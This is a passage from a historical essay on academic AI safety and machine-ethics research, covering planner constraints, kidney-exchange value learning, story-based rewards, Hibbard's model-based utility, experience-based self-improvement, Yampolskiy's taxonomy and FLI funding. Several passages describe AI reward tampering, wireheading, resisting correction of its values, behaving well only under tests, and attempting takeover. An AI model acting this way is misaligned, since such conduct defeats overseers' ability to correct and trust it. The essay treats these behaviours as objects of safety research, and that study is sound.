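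These rates measure how often AI can meet a specification somebody has already written, not how often that specification matches what users want. Vericoding is therefore most promising for software with a clear purpose, such as the messaging app Signal, which Tegmark's team is working on. It also works only if people can turn what a network has learned into an ordinary program. Tegmark conjectures that this will become easier as networks become more intelligent. If he is wrong, people will still have to run the most capable networks directly, without such a proof.

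## How did university researchers try to teach machines ethical limits?

Proving that a machine is safe requires a definition of harm. Several university groups tried to write one, or to have machines learn it from people. They started from a fault in planning software. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal, and it ignores anything the goal leaves out. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a user telling a program to bring disk use below 90%. The program does this by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up to tape.

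FLI's 2015 grants supported Daniel Weld at the University of Washington, Francesca Rossi at Padova and Vincent Conitzer at Duke. Groups at Georgia Tech and Brown also worked on teaching machines ethical limits. The five groups asked people for different kinds of input and had the machine use it in different ways.

| Group | What people provide | What the method produces |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Logical conditions that the agent must respect | A plan that reaches the goal without breaking them |
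| Padova | The preferences of everyone involved, and ethical principles | A joint decision |
| Duke | Judgements about moral dilemmas | A verdict on an action, or a ranking of options |
| Georgia Tech | Stories about everyday tasks | A reward function |
| Brown | A range of possible ethical utility functions, and evidence about which is right | A policy for learning and acting |

### Constraints on a planner

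In Isaac Asimov's fiction, the first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni turned part of this law into two kinds of constraint, each applying to a condition C, such as "this file exists".

- *dont-disturb(C)*: if C is true at the start, no action may make it false at any point.
- *restore(C)*: if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false.

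A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over a restore constraint. The agent would therefore refuse an order if it could carry it out only by destroying the last copy of a file, but it would obey an order even if doing so left a compressed file uncompressed.

In the disk example, the constraint is that every file must either be on tape or still exist. Before the planner adds "delete this file" to its plan, it checks whether the deletion would break the constraint. If so, it can copy the file to tape first or free space another way. Each check is quick, and the constraints cannot contradict one another because doing nothing satisfies them all.

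Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its world, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has a predictable result. Their approach also requires someone to list the conditions, a difficulty that Amodei and colleagues later illustrated with an office full of breakable things. The part of Asimov's law about inaction is even harder to implement. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find a machine that tried to protect them from themselves "extremely annoying". Such a machine might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working.

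More than twenty years later, planners still did not understand harm, according to a Future of Life Institute project summary, almost certainly Weld's. The project aimed to give agents social norms that they would not "knowingly violate", even in uncertain surroundings. An agent that cannot recognise a file as irreplaceable could still delete it, because it would not be knowingly violating a norm.

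### When a group has to decide

Rossi expected people and machines to make many decisions together, in areas such as driving and health care. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* lists a recommended grant of $275,000 for her project. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues argued that both the machines taking part in a joint decision and the procedure for reaching it should follow ethical principles.

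Combining people's preferences is difficult even when the choice isn't an ethical one. Suppose three passengers in a driverless car have to choose between routes A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever route the car takes, a majority would prefer another.

If an ethical rule forbids route C because it involves driving too fast past a school, the majority chooses A over B. If the rule forbids A instead, B wins. A constraint on one route can therefore change the choice between the others.

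Rossi also considered softer methods, which *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) briefly describes. One combines people's preferences with a moral ranking of the options. If that ranking counts as one more vote, enough selfish passengers can outvote it. No majority can override a strict constraint, but somebody has to decide what it forbids.

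### Games with moral players

At Duke, Conitzer worked with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and others to find a general method for moral decisions, so that each application would not need its own set of rules. They wanted the method to be as useful across applications as expected utility had been for AI.

One approach used game theory. In the *trust game*, a player receives $100 and can give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and passes it to a second player, who can return any amount. If both players care only about money, the second will return nothing, so the first will give up nothing. Real people generally give money in both roles.

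Conitzer and two other colleagues had proposed a method in 2008 that comes closer to this behaviour. It solves the game for selfish players, changes their preferences in light of the result, and solves it again. In the selfish solution, the first player keeps her $100 and the second gets nothing. After the change, the second player wants her to end up with at least $100, as long as he does no worse than before. If she gives up $50, he receives $150 and returns at least $50. His obligation depends on what she did, which would not be the case if the method only added concern for her welfare to his utility function.

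The method covers only games with two players who can both see everything that has happened. Game theory also leaves out some distinctions that many people consider important, such as the one between allowing a death and causing one. If a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it towards another, the two choices are equivalent in the standard diagram of the game. Conitzer and colleagues suggested marking one choice as passive so that a program could tell them apart.

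Their other approach was machine learning. Researchers would describe dilemmas by their morally relevant features, ask people what was right, and train a program to predict their answers.

### Who should get the kidney?

The Duke group tested part of this approach on kidney exchanges. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with other patients in the same position, and an algorithm looks for the best set of swaps. Committees often set the algorithm's priorities ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, based those priorities on ordinary people's judgements instead.

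They first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name four things a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four it ought not to. Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Habits that affect health received 53 and 5, general health 44 and 9, and having dependants 18 and 5. The researchers kept the top three factors. They had given age as an example in the instructions, which probably increased its total.

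A new group of 289 workers then compared eight fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Every worker saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should receive a single kidney.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
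|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that someone chooses patient i over patient j is

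P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

For the top two patients, this is 1/1.236, or 81%. The scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how much more they think that patient matters. If everyone slightly preferred younger patients, the model would still give those patients enormously higher scores.

The algorithm used the scores only to break ties. It first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the solution with the highest total score among those with that number, so it would never give up a transplant to favour a younger patient.

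Freedman and colleagues compared this algorithm with the standard one in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm treated all eight types of patient alike, while the new one matched the highest-scoring type almost twice as often as the lowest. Nearly all of the difference was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

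The exact scores hardly mattered, since the researchers got very similar results with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. The two sets of weights can lead to opposite choices, but such cases evidently made little difference in the simulations. For example, with the original scores, treating the top and bottom patients is worth 1.003 and treating two second-ranked patients is worth 0.472. With the evenly spaced weights, the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, so the choice is reversed.

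Freedman and colleagues advised against using their weights in a real exchange, because the workers might not represent the public and nobody had told them the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. The researchers wanted patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part in any real version. Including them would make the process fairer, but people could still disagree about whether a heavy drinker deserves to wait longer.

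### Rewards from stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison at Georgia Tech thought a machine could learn how people behave from stories, without anyone having to write down the rules. Their 2016 paper, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a robot that has to collect a prescription as quickly as possible. Without further guidance, it might learn that robbing the pharmacy is fastest.

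Their system, Quixote, turns stories into a reward in four steps.

1. It groups sentences that describe the same event and discards those that fit no group.
2. It arranges the events in a tree, so that each path through the tree is one version of the story.
3. It gives the agent a reward for reaching the next event on a path. Events that appear in more of the stories earn more.
4. The agent learns by trial and error, filling in any actions that the storytellers left out.

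The tree records which events have already happened. Without it, the agent could walk in and out of a building forever and collect a reward each time, like the racing boat that circled in a lagoon.

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tried to teach ethical limits to an agent, called the Quixote agent, in a simple simulated town. The agent got a prescription, withdrew money and paid for strong drugs. When it could not get a prescription, it bought weaker drugs instead of stealing the strong ones. People who watched replays compared it with an agent rewarded only for bringing drugs home. They judged the Quixote agent more humanlike in 74 of 108 comparisons and the other agent in 20.

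The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers wrote all 213 stories themselves and matched the events to the agent's actions by hand. The agent followed scripts in which people paid, but it had no concept of theft. It is unclear what it would do in a situation the stories did not cover.

### Acting without knowing what is right

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016), Abel, MacGlashan and Littman at Brown criticised systems that rely on fixed ethical rules, because such systems cannot reason about anything their designers left out. Like the Berkeley group, they proposed an agent that does not know the true utility function and learns about it from what people do and say.

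One of their examples was Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd problem from Stuart Armstrong of FHI. The agent assigns equal probability to two possibilities: that it should bake a cake, or that it should kill three people. Baking is worth 1 if it is right, killing is worth 3 if it is right, and the wrong choice is worth 0. Baking therefore has an expected value of 0.5 and killing 1.5. Asking first and then doing the right thing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But asking delays the reward by a step. If the agent values a reward one step later at less than three-quarters of an immediate one, and the problem ends once it bakes or kills, it will kill without asking.

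The example also depends on how the two possibilities are scaled. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that baking is right and cannot ask. Baking has an expected value of 0.9 and killing 0.3, so the agent bakes. If killing were worth 30 instead of 3 under the other theory, its expected value would be 3, and the agent would kill. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* warns that it is often unclear how to put rewards from different moral theories on a common scale.

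Abel and colleagues also replied to Bostrom's argument that a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner would turn to wireheading. They said the argument applied only to agents that maximise observed reward, which theirs does not. Unreliable evidence could still mislead their agent, as in the Canberra group's work on corrupted reward. Finding the best policy for such an agent is impractical in general, and no computer can do it if the agent plans for an unlimited future.

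### Was this research about AGI?

Riedl and Harrison connected their work to AGI most directly, writing in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* that value alignment should stop an AGI from harming people, whether intentionally or not. Riedl nevertheless called Quixote a "primitive first step" towards general moral reasoning and thought it best suited to robots with a limited purpose. The Brown group had an idealised agent in mind and answered Bostrom directly, although Michael Littman, one of its members, was sceptical about long-term risk.

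According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer wanted machines to be able to make the hard moral choices that people make every day. He was not trying to prevent a disaster caused by rogue AI, which he thought would not be a viable threat for a very long time. Rossi's examples, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, were also close to existing technology.

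The kidney algorithm chooses from a fixed set of possible matches, using features people have already approved. An AGI would have to identify for itself which features matter in a new situation. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that their method was best suited to narrow subjects where the relevant features are clear, and that AI lacked the common sense for broader moral judgement. Language models have removed part of this obstacle because they can discuss a dilemma in ordinary language. Conitzer and colleagues had to describe dilemmas more abstractly because the language software of 2017 was not good enough. But the ability to predict what people would condemn does not give a machine a reason to avoid doing it, and Ernest Davis's proposal had the same weakness.

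### Can combined judgements be better than people's own?

Conitzer and colleagues responded to the common objection that a machine that learns morality from people will never be more moral than they are. They argued that combining many people's judgements could cancel out individual mistakes. A program might also identify general principles that people had not noticed, which they could use to improve their own judgement.

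The reply about mistakes is correct if the mistakes are independent. A majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, but only about 2% of the time if a shared prejudice lowers that chance to 40%. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that people have biases they themselves reject. Leaving race out of the patient descriptions kept the algorithm from using it directly, but the researchers warned that subtler biases could remain.

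People may also judge the same dilemma differently if its wording changes or if they see it after a different one. Conitzer and colleagues pointed out that a program would have to reproduce these effects to predict human judgements, but might have to avoid them to judge coherently.

The same questions have come up again with language models. In preference training, developers often use the Bradley–Terry model to turn people's choices between answers into a reward. Suppose three of five users rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 7. The model therefore gives B the highest score, although three of the five users prefer A to B. Without C, which no user ranks first, A would have scored highest.

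Social choice theory has long studied how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. In 2024 Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and others argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the theory could help developers decide whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine their answers. However, voting rules cannot remove disagreement between people, and no rule satisfies every reasonable requirement at once.

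*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) accounted for differences between people in the Duke data instead of fitting one set of scores to everyone. It used a model that economists developed to study markets where buyers have different tastes. The exchange still has to choose one set of transplants, so the choice will go against some people's preferences.

Conitzer has also returned to whether machines should make moral decisions at all. *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* observes that moral reasoning, unlike logic and probability, still has no widely accepted mathematical framework, which makes it hard to know how far to trust a machine's moral decisions.

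## What did AGI researchers at other universities propose?

The ethics groups mostly worked on decisions that existing software could help with. A few academics elsewhere wrote about AI that would match or exceed human abilities. Bill Hibbard at the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed a theoretical design for such an agent. Bas Steunebrink and his colleagues in Switzerland and Iceland wanted to teach one through experience, and Roman Yampolskiy in Louisville catalogued the ways AI could become dangerous.

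None of them worked in a safety group like Hutter's or Russell's, but they had links to the dedicated organisations. Hibbard's book lists MIRI as his second affiliation, and FLI grants paid for some of Steunebrink's and Yampolskiy's work.

### Utility from a learned model of the world

In 2001 Hibbard proposed an AI that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people so that they always looked happy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes an AI that first earns its reward by helping someone, then operates on that person's brain so that the reward comes whether or not it helps.

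*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) replaced the reward with a utility function computed from the agent's model of the world. Engineers already did this when they wrote the model themselves, as for a driverless car. Hibbard proposed doing it for an agent that learns its own model. The designers describe what they want, and the agent looks for the part of its model that fits the description. For example, if its utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, it first has to find John Smith and his health in the model.

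One of his examples shows why such an agent would not use a delusion box to fake its own observations. A switch keeps its position for four steps and then settles at random. The agent sees the switch on a display and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the display, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites the display, it can only guess and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the display alone.

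The example is favourable because the agent's whole task is to predict. An agent responsible for John Smith's health needs information only to the extent that it helps keep him healthy. It still gains nothing from a false reading, as long as its model identifies the reading as false.

Hibbard admitted that his argument needs some randomness in the world. An agent in a fully predictable world could learn all the rules and then stop observing it. He thought this did not matter in practice because our universe is random. A more serious problem, which he also admitted, is that the designers' description may match nothing in the model, or several things. Hutter's group later faced a similar difficulty when it used Hibbard's idea in its work on reward tampering.

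### Simulated people who judge the future

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* first proposes model-based utility, then a three-step method for getting the utility function from people.

1. One agent watches the world and learns a model of it, including the people, but does not act. Separate assistants, each talking to only one person, supply the conversations it learns from.
2. A second agent uses the model to plan. It shows each possible future to simulated versions of everyone, who score it from 0 to 1.
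3. The agent combines the scores, giving extra weight to improvements for people whose scores are low, and chooses its actions accordingly.

The simulated judges are the people of today, not the people who would live in that future. Suppose today's people rate one future 0.7 and another 0.1, because in the second the agent has operated on everyone's brain. The altered people would rate the second future 1, so an agent that used their ratings would operate. An agent that uses the ratings of today's people will not. For much the same reason, Ernest Davis had wanted the judges to be people who were already dead.

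The agent counts people who die in a possible future as 0. If it left them out, it could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. For example, two people at 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5. If the second person died, the average would rise to 0.9 if the agent left them out, but fall to 0.45 if it counted them as 0.

A fixed panel of judges would go out of date, and Hibbard doubted that anyone today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. The agent must therefore update the panel. But an agent that maximises its current utility function has a reason to prevent updates, as the Canberra group also found.

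The third part of the proposal is meant to solve this. The agent learns a model of itself from the record of its past actions and how people valued the results at the time, and uses that model to estimate the value of its next action. Hibbard argued that the agent has no reason to stop the updates because they are part of the pattern it learns.

He also wanted to stop the agent from gaining by changing people's values. The agent compares how people before and after an action would score the same events. In the strictest version, if people at any later time would give higher scores, the agent values the action at 0. This would discourage brain surgery, but also a school that taught children to enjoy music, because they would score some events higher afterwards.

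Hibbard acknowledged that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources of this universe, so a real agent would have to approximate them. The agents would also be "very intrusive", because they would have to observe everyone closely, and he wrote that this did not suit his somewhat libertarian instincts. He trusted the judgement of the population as a whole, though he noted that the Nazis had come to power in a democracy. Because it would be hard to prove that such an agent was ethical, he suggested estimating the probability of failure and minimising it.

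### Planning for machines nobody has built

Hibbard and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, defended this kind of theory in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014). They observed that engineers mostly relied on testing and formal methods, which apply only to a particular system that already exists. They wanted to add a third method, which uses the mathematical structure of a whole class of future agents to predict how those agents will behave. Ring and Orseau's results on the delusion box were one example.

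They compared this with earlier work on machines that nobody could yet build. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics would allow people to write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Several years before engineers built computers, Alan Turing worked out what they could and could not do.

The comparison supports doing such research early, but it gives less reason to expect reliable results. Feynman could assume that future devices would obey the same physics, but no comparable law guarantees that a future AGI will resemble AIXI. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged that some experts doubted approximations of AIXI would lead to human-level AI. They argued that the model was still useful because it was the first complete enough to support formal arguments about generally intelligent agents.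 This justifies using AIXI to find possible problems more than it justifies trusting solutions based on it.

### Raising an AI through experience

Steunebrink thought proofs were the wrong way to make a self-improving machine safe. FLI recommended $196,650 for his project on *experience-based AI* (EXPAI) at IDSIA. The project's abstract, reproduced by Revathi Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, gives three objections to proofs.

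- They rely on idealised assumptions that describe neither the world nor the desired constraints accurately.
- Because of Löb's theorem, a self-modifying system that relies on proofs gradually loses trust in its future selves.
- Finding a worthwhile change that the system can prove beneficial takes either enormous foresight or an impossibly long search.

The third complaint applies to the Gödel machine, which Steunebrink's colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed. According to *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel and colleagues, 2013), the machine's original method lists theorems until one happens to show that a certain change would be good. If each step of a proof offered ten choices, there would be 10²⁰ possible 20-step proofs. Steunebrink knew the problem well because he had worked with Schmidhuber on how to implement the machine.

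An EXPAI system makes a very small, reversible addition to itself and tests it over time, rather than trying to prove anything about the change beforehand. The system gradually relies more on the addition if experience supports it, and drops it otherwise. A household robot might add the rule that wet floors are slippery, give it little weight at first, and increase that weight each time its wheels slip. A prototype called AERA learned to take part in real-time dialogue with people by observing them.

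The system starts from a small "seed" of code, so most of what it knows comes from its teachers. Steunebrink argued for this approach in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), written with Schmidhuber and Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University. He told Davey (2016), in *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, that the team was working out what to teach an agent, in what order, and how to test what it had understood. If the agent failed a test, the team would teach the lesson again or rethink its approach. In slides from January 2017, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017), he distinguished the responsibility of an AI's builders from that of its teachers.

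### Can early behaviour vouch for later behaviour?

Gradual teaching lets people find and correct mistakes while the machine is still weak. But a good record during teaching is limited evidence about later behaviour. An agent that fails 0.3% of the time would still pass 1,000 independent tests without a failure about once in 20 attempts, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Over a million similar decisions, it would fail about 3,000 times.

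Even that estimate is reliable only if the agent stays the same and later situations resemble the tests. But a self-improving agent changes, and Steunebrink's objection to proofs, that nobody can foresee every environment an agent will face, also applies to tests.

Small changes can also add up. If each change makes the agent 0.1% less cautious, and the teachers can detect only a 1% difference between consecutive versions, they will miss every change. After 1,000 changes, the agent will have only 37% of its original caution. The teachers could compare it with the original, but the original was a beginner that never faced most of the adult's decisions. Reversing a change also can't undo what the agent did in the meantime.

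As with Weller's traps, a more capable agent might also recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

Steunebrink's group wanted an agent's values to become constraints that the agent would protect "against violation and interference". This is reassuring if the teachers taught the right values, but if they made a mistake, the agent might resist correction, as the Canberra group's realistic agent does.

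Researchers now build self-improving systems out of language models, but checking the improvements is still difficult. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of the subject, draws on deep learning for ways to choose updates and control overfitting, where a system does well on the examples used to tune it but worse elsewhere. Chen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, identifies the field's most neglected area as measuring self-improvement well enough for governance.

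Schmidhuber is still optimistic about the technology and told Der Spiegel (2026) that models would overcome the barriers that now prevent them from improving themselves. Another interviewee, Yang, was less sure and considered verification the real gap. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a survey of self-improving systems that Schmidhuber co-wrote.

### Eight routes to dangerous AI

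Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classified dangerous systems by when and why they became dangerous. The possible causes were deliberate acts, design mistakes, the system's surroundings, and changes the system made to itself.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer or tester sabotages the software | A hacker reverses a goal's sign, so a system meant to cure cancer tries to cause it |
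| By mistake | Designers give the system a goal that disregards human safety | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | People run an AI they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
| Independently | A self-improving system abandons its built-in rules | A system passes every test for years, then tries to take over |

Yampolskiy warned that many problems fit more than one category, and that the line between the two stages is very blurred for a system that keeps improving itself.

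He considered deliberate malice the most important danger, although most safety research dealt with mistakes. He argued that somebody building a malicious AI could include every other kind of fault, so the worst deliberate design should be at least as dangerous as the worst accident. He added that sceptics who dismiss accidents as avoidable cannot dismiss an AI that somebody has made dangerous on purpose. Both points are sound, but the first concerns only how bad the outcome could be. Whether malice is a likelier cause of disaster than error would also depend on how many people want to build such a system and are able to.

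The taxonomy gives no probabilities. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), which applies it to machine learning, notes that it covers dangerous routes regardless of their likelihood or severity. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) project that partly funded Yampolskiy's paper was probably meant to help provide the missing probabilities. An FLI summary that matches the project proposes modelling the routes to superintelligence with fault trees, diagrams that combine the probabilities of separate failures. If a disaster requires both a design error with a probability of 1 in 10 and an independent shutdown failure with a probability of 1 in 20, its probability is 1 in 200, though the first two probabilities are hard to estimate.

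*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) recommends using taxonomies like Yampolskiy's as checklists, going through the dangers one at a time to find methods that would block each. It treats overlap between categories as useful redundancy. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used Yampolskiy's scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes. It describes the scheme as simple and comprehensive, and reports that it had 116 citations, the fifth most among the papers it reviewed.

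### What a list of failures can support

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) also listed 16 AI failures between 1959 and 2016. (The second author seems to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling software.) For example, in 1982 a program designed to make discoveries found a way to cheat instead, and in 2016 a Twitter chatbot became abusive. The list includes only the first case of each kind of failure and leaves out failures caused deliberately, such as by hacking.

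Yampolskiy and Spellchecker saw an exponential trend because ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 or 2016. But by then there were also far more AI systems, and more people reporting on them. If the number of systems grows tenfold while each becomes half as likely to fail, the number of failures still grows fivefold. Recent cases are easier to remember too, and Yampolskiy thanked his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples.

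It is also unclear what counts as a failure. The paper mentions a Go program's victory over a world champion as a sign of progress, but lists a single game lost by a program of that standard as a failure. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker admitted that, depending on the criteria, the list could grow almost indefinitely.

The list is better evidence that certain kinds of failure happen. The cheating program shows that reward hacking was a practical problem decades before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The list also supports the paper's modest generalisation that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it, though failing to tell a funny joke is very different from causing a catastrophe.

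Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argued that every security system eventually fails, and that a superintelligent system might need to fail only once to destroy everyone. Whether failure is inevitable depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of failure within a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. We cannot tell from a list of past failures which pattern a future AGI would follow.

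They did not think a ban on AGI could work, because cheaper hardware would eventually allow small teams to build it. They recommended relying on narrow AI, which they thought could provide most of the benefits.

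## What became of the researchers and the funding?

By the end of 2019, most of the younger researchers in this history had left their universities for company laboratories, where they continued to work on safety. The table covers eleven people, five from Marcus Hutter's circle and six from elsewhere.

| Person | Post in 2016 | Post at the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus Hutter | Professor, ANU | Google DeepMind and ANU |
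| Tom Everitt | Doctoral student, ANU | Google DeepMind and ANU |
| Jan Leike | ANU, then FHI | Google DeepMind |
| Daniel Filan | ANU | Doctoral student, CHAI |
| Laurent Orseau | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student, Stanford | Professor, Berkeley |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student, Berkeley, then OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Percy Liang | Professor, Stanford | Professor, Stanford |
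| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Doctoral student, CHAI |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Doctoral student, Harvard, then Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Ramana Kumar | Doctoral student, Cambridge | Google DeepMind |

At the start of 2016 only Orseau worked for a company. Four years later seven of the eleven did, including Hutter and Everitt, who kept their ties to ANU. Everitt and colleagues still listed only ANU as their affiliation in 2018, so Hutter and Everitt probably joined DeepMind that year or the next. Filan and Hadfield-Menell were at CHAI, a dedicated centre inside a university, and only Liang and Steinhardt held ordinary academic posts.

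This is a hand-picked sample, and it exaggerates the move to industry. Eight of the eleven were students or recent graduates in 2016 and would have needed a new job soon anyway. Six of those eight had finished their doctorates by 2019, and five of the six worked for companies. The two professors, Hutter and Liang, kept their university posts. Most of FLI's other university grant holders were also professors, so a table of all 24 would probably show far more people staying in their posts. The sample was also drawn from people whose later work is well known, so it leaves out anyone who lost interest in safety.

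Some of the eleven moved again. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT in 2021. Leike went to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team, according to the early 2026 Transformer article *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

### Was there a funding gap in 2018?

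In his AI Impacts article, Sebastian Farquhar called the end of several grants in 2018 a potential "funding cliff", though he thought other funders might appear in time. He also expected some researchers trained under the grants to join larger centres.

FLI opened a second competition in December 2017. Its president, Max Tegmark, explained in Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) that FLI was now concentrating on AGI, which he considered the most controversial and most important topic. FLI thought near-term safety research was well enough established by then. According to Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million, and ten shared $2 million. About one in 18 applicants received an award, compared with one in eight in 2015. The money came from Musk's original gift and was about half of what FLI had held back.

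Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists the winners.

| Lead researcher | Institution | Award | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Hutter | ANU | $276,000 | How could people control a superintelligent agent? |
| Allan Dafoe | Yale | $276,000 | What institutions could govern advanced AI? |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $250,000 | How can a robot learn from people whose preferences differ? |
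| Owain Evans | Oxford | $225,000 | Can people split difficult reasoning into small, separate tasks? |
| The Anh Han | Teesside | $224,747 | What would make competitors in an AI race keep a safety agreement? |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Cambridge | $220,000 | What does "general" mean, and how does generality affect risk? |
| Peter Stone | Texas | $200,000 | Can agents learn morality from the disapproval of human teammates? |
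| Josh Tenenbaum | MIT | $150,000 | How do people cooperate in unfamiliar situations? |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford | $100,000 | How can a machine infer rewards when several agents interact? |
| James Miller | Smith College | $78,289 | What should AGI theorists know about utility functions? |

Hutter received nothing from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, but his 2018 award was one of the two largest. His summary in the institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* identifies four gaps in the theory behind AIXI. The agent does not model itself reliably, it is the only agent in its world, it does not explore safely, and nobody knows how to give it goals that match human values. Hutter's later papers on embedded agents took up the first two. By 2019 he also had a post at DeepMind, which partly overlapped with this grant for university research.

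Evans's project tested Christiano's idea of having a person supervise an AI with help from the previous version of that AI, so that the supervisor stays ahead as the system improves. This works only if people can break a hard problem into pieces that a helper can solve without seeing the whole. AI systems were not yet good enough to act as the helper, so Evans proposed using people in that role to study whether this could be done.

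FLI called these grants "AGI safety", but not all of the projects were clearly about AGI. Sadigh, Stone, Tenenbaum and Ermon, who received $700,000 between them, wrote summaries about robots and teamwork that don't mention AGI. Sadigh's is about drivers and robot arms, though she told Conn that the work could help build algorithms for AGIs. The other six projects, which received $1.3 million, meet the criterion applied earlier to the 2015 grants, because their summaries are mainly about predicting or controlling far more capable AI. Excluding Evans, who worked at FHI, the university researchers on these six projects received about $1.1 million, compared with about $600,000 in 2015. FLI therefore gave professors modestly more for work on AGI, from a much smaller budget.

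FLI's total spending rose from $2 million in 2017 to $3 million in 2018, so the funding cliff that Farquhar feared did not appear in the total. But most of the 2018 money went to the ten new teams, and Ermon and Evans were the only 2015 winners to win again. The other 2015 winners needed other funding once their grants ended.

Open Philanthropy's grants to Berkeley, Stanford and Montreal averaged about $2 million a year in total, while FLI's first round had given university researchers about $1.2 million a year. University funding continued, but it now supported a few large groups more than many small projects. Professors who had held the small grants, such as those in Chicago and Padova, were not obviously better off.

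Later funding programmes were much larger. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme with Open Philanthropy on the safety of learning systems. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research, twenty times FLI's 2018 round, though researchers outside universities could also apply.

### What did the 2015 grants produce?

FLI mostly measured its first round by counting publications and events. Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) gives more than 40 academic publications, 15 workshops and five university courses in the first year and a half. For 2017, FLI counted 33 papers, or about one for each research project. If the two counts don't overlap, they add up to more than 70 papers by the end of 2017. Yet in July 2018 Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, put the total at "over 40", which may have been an old figure.

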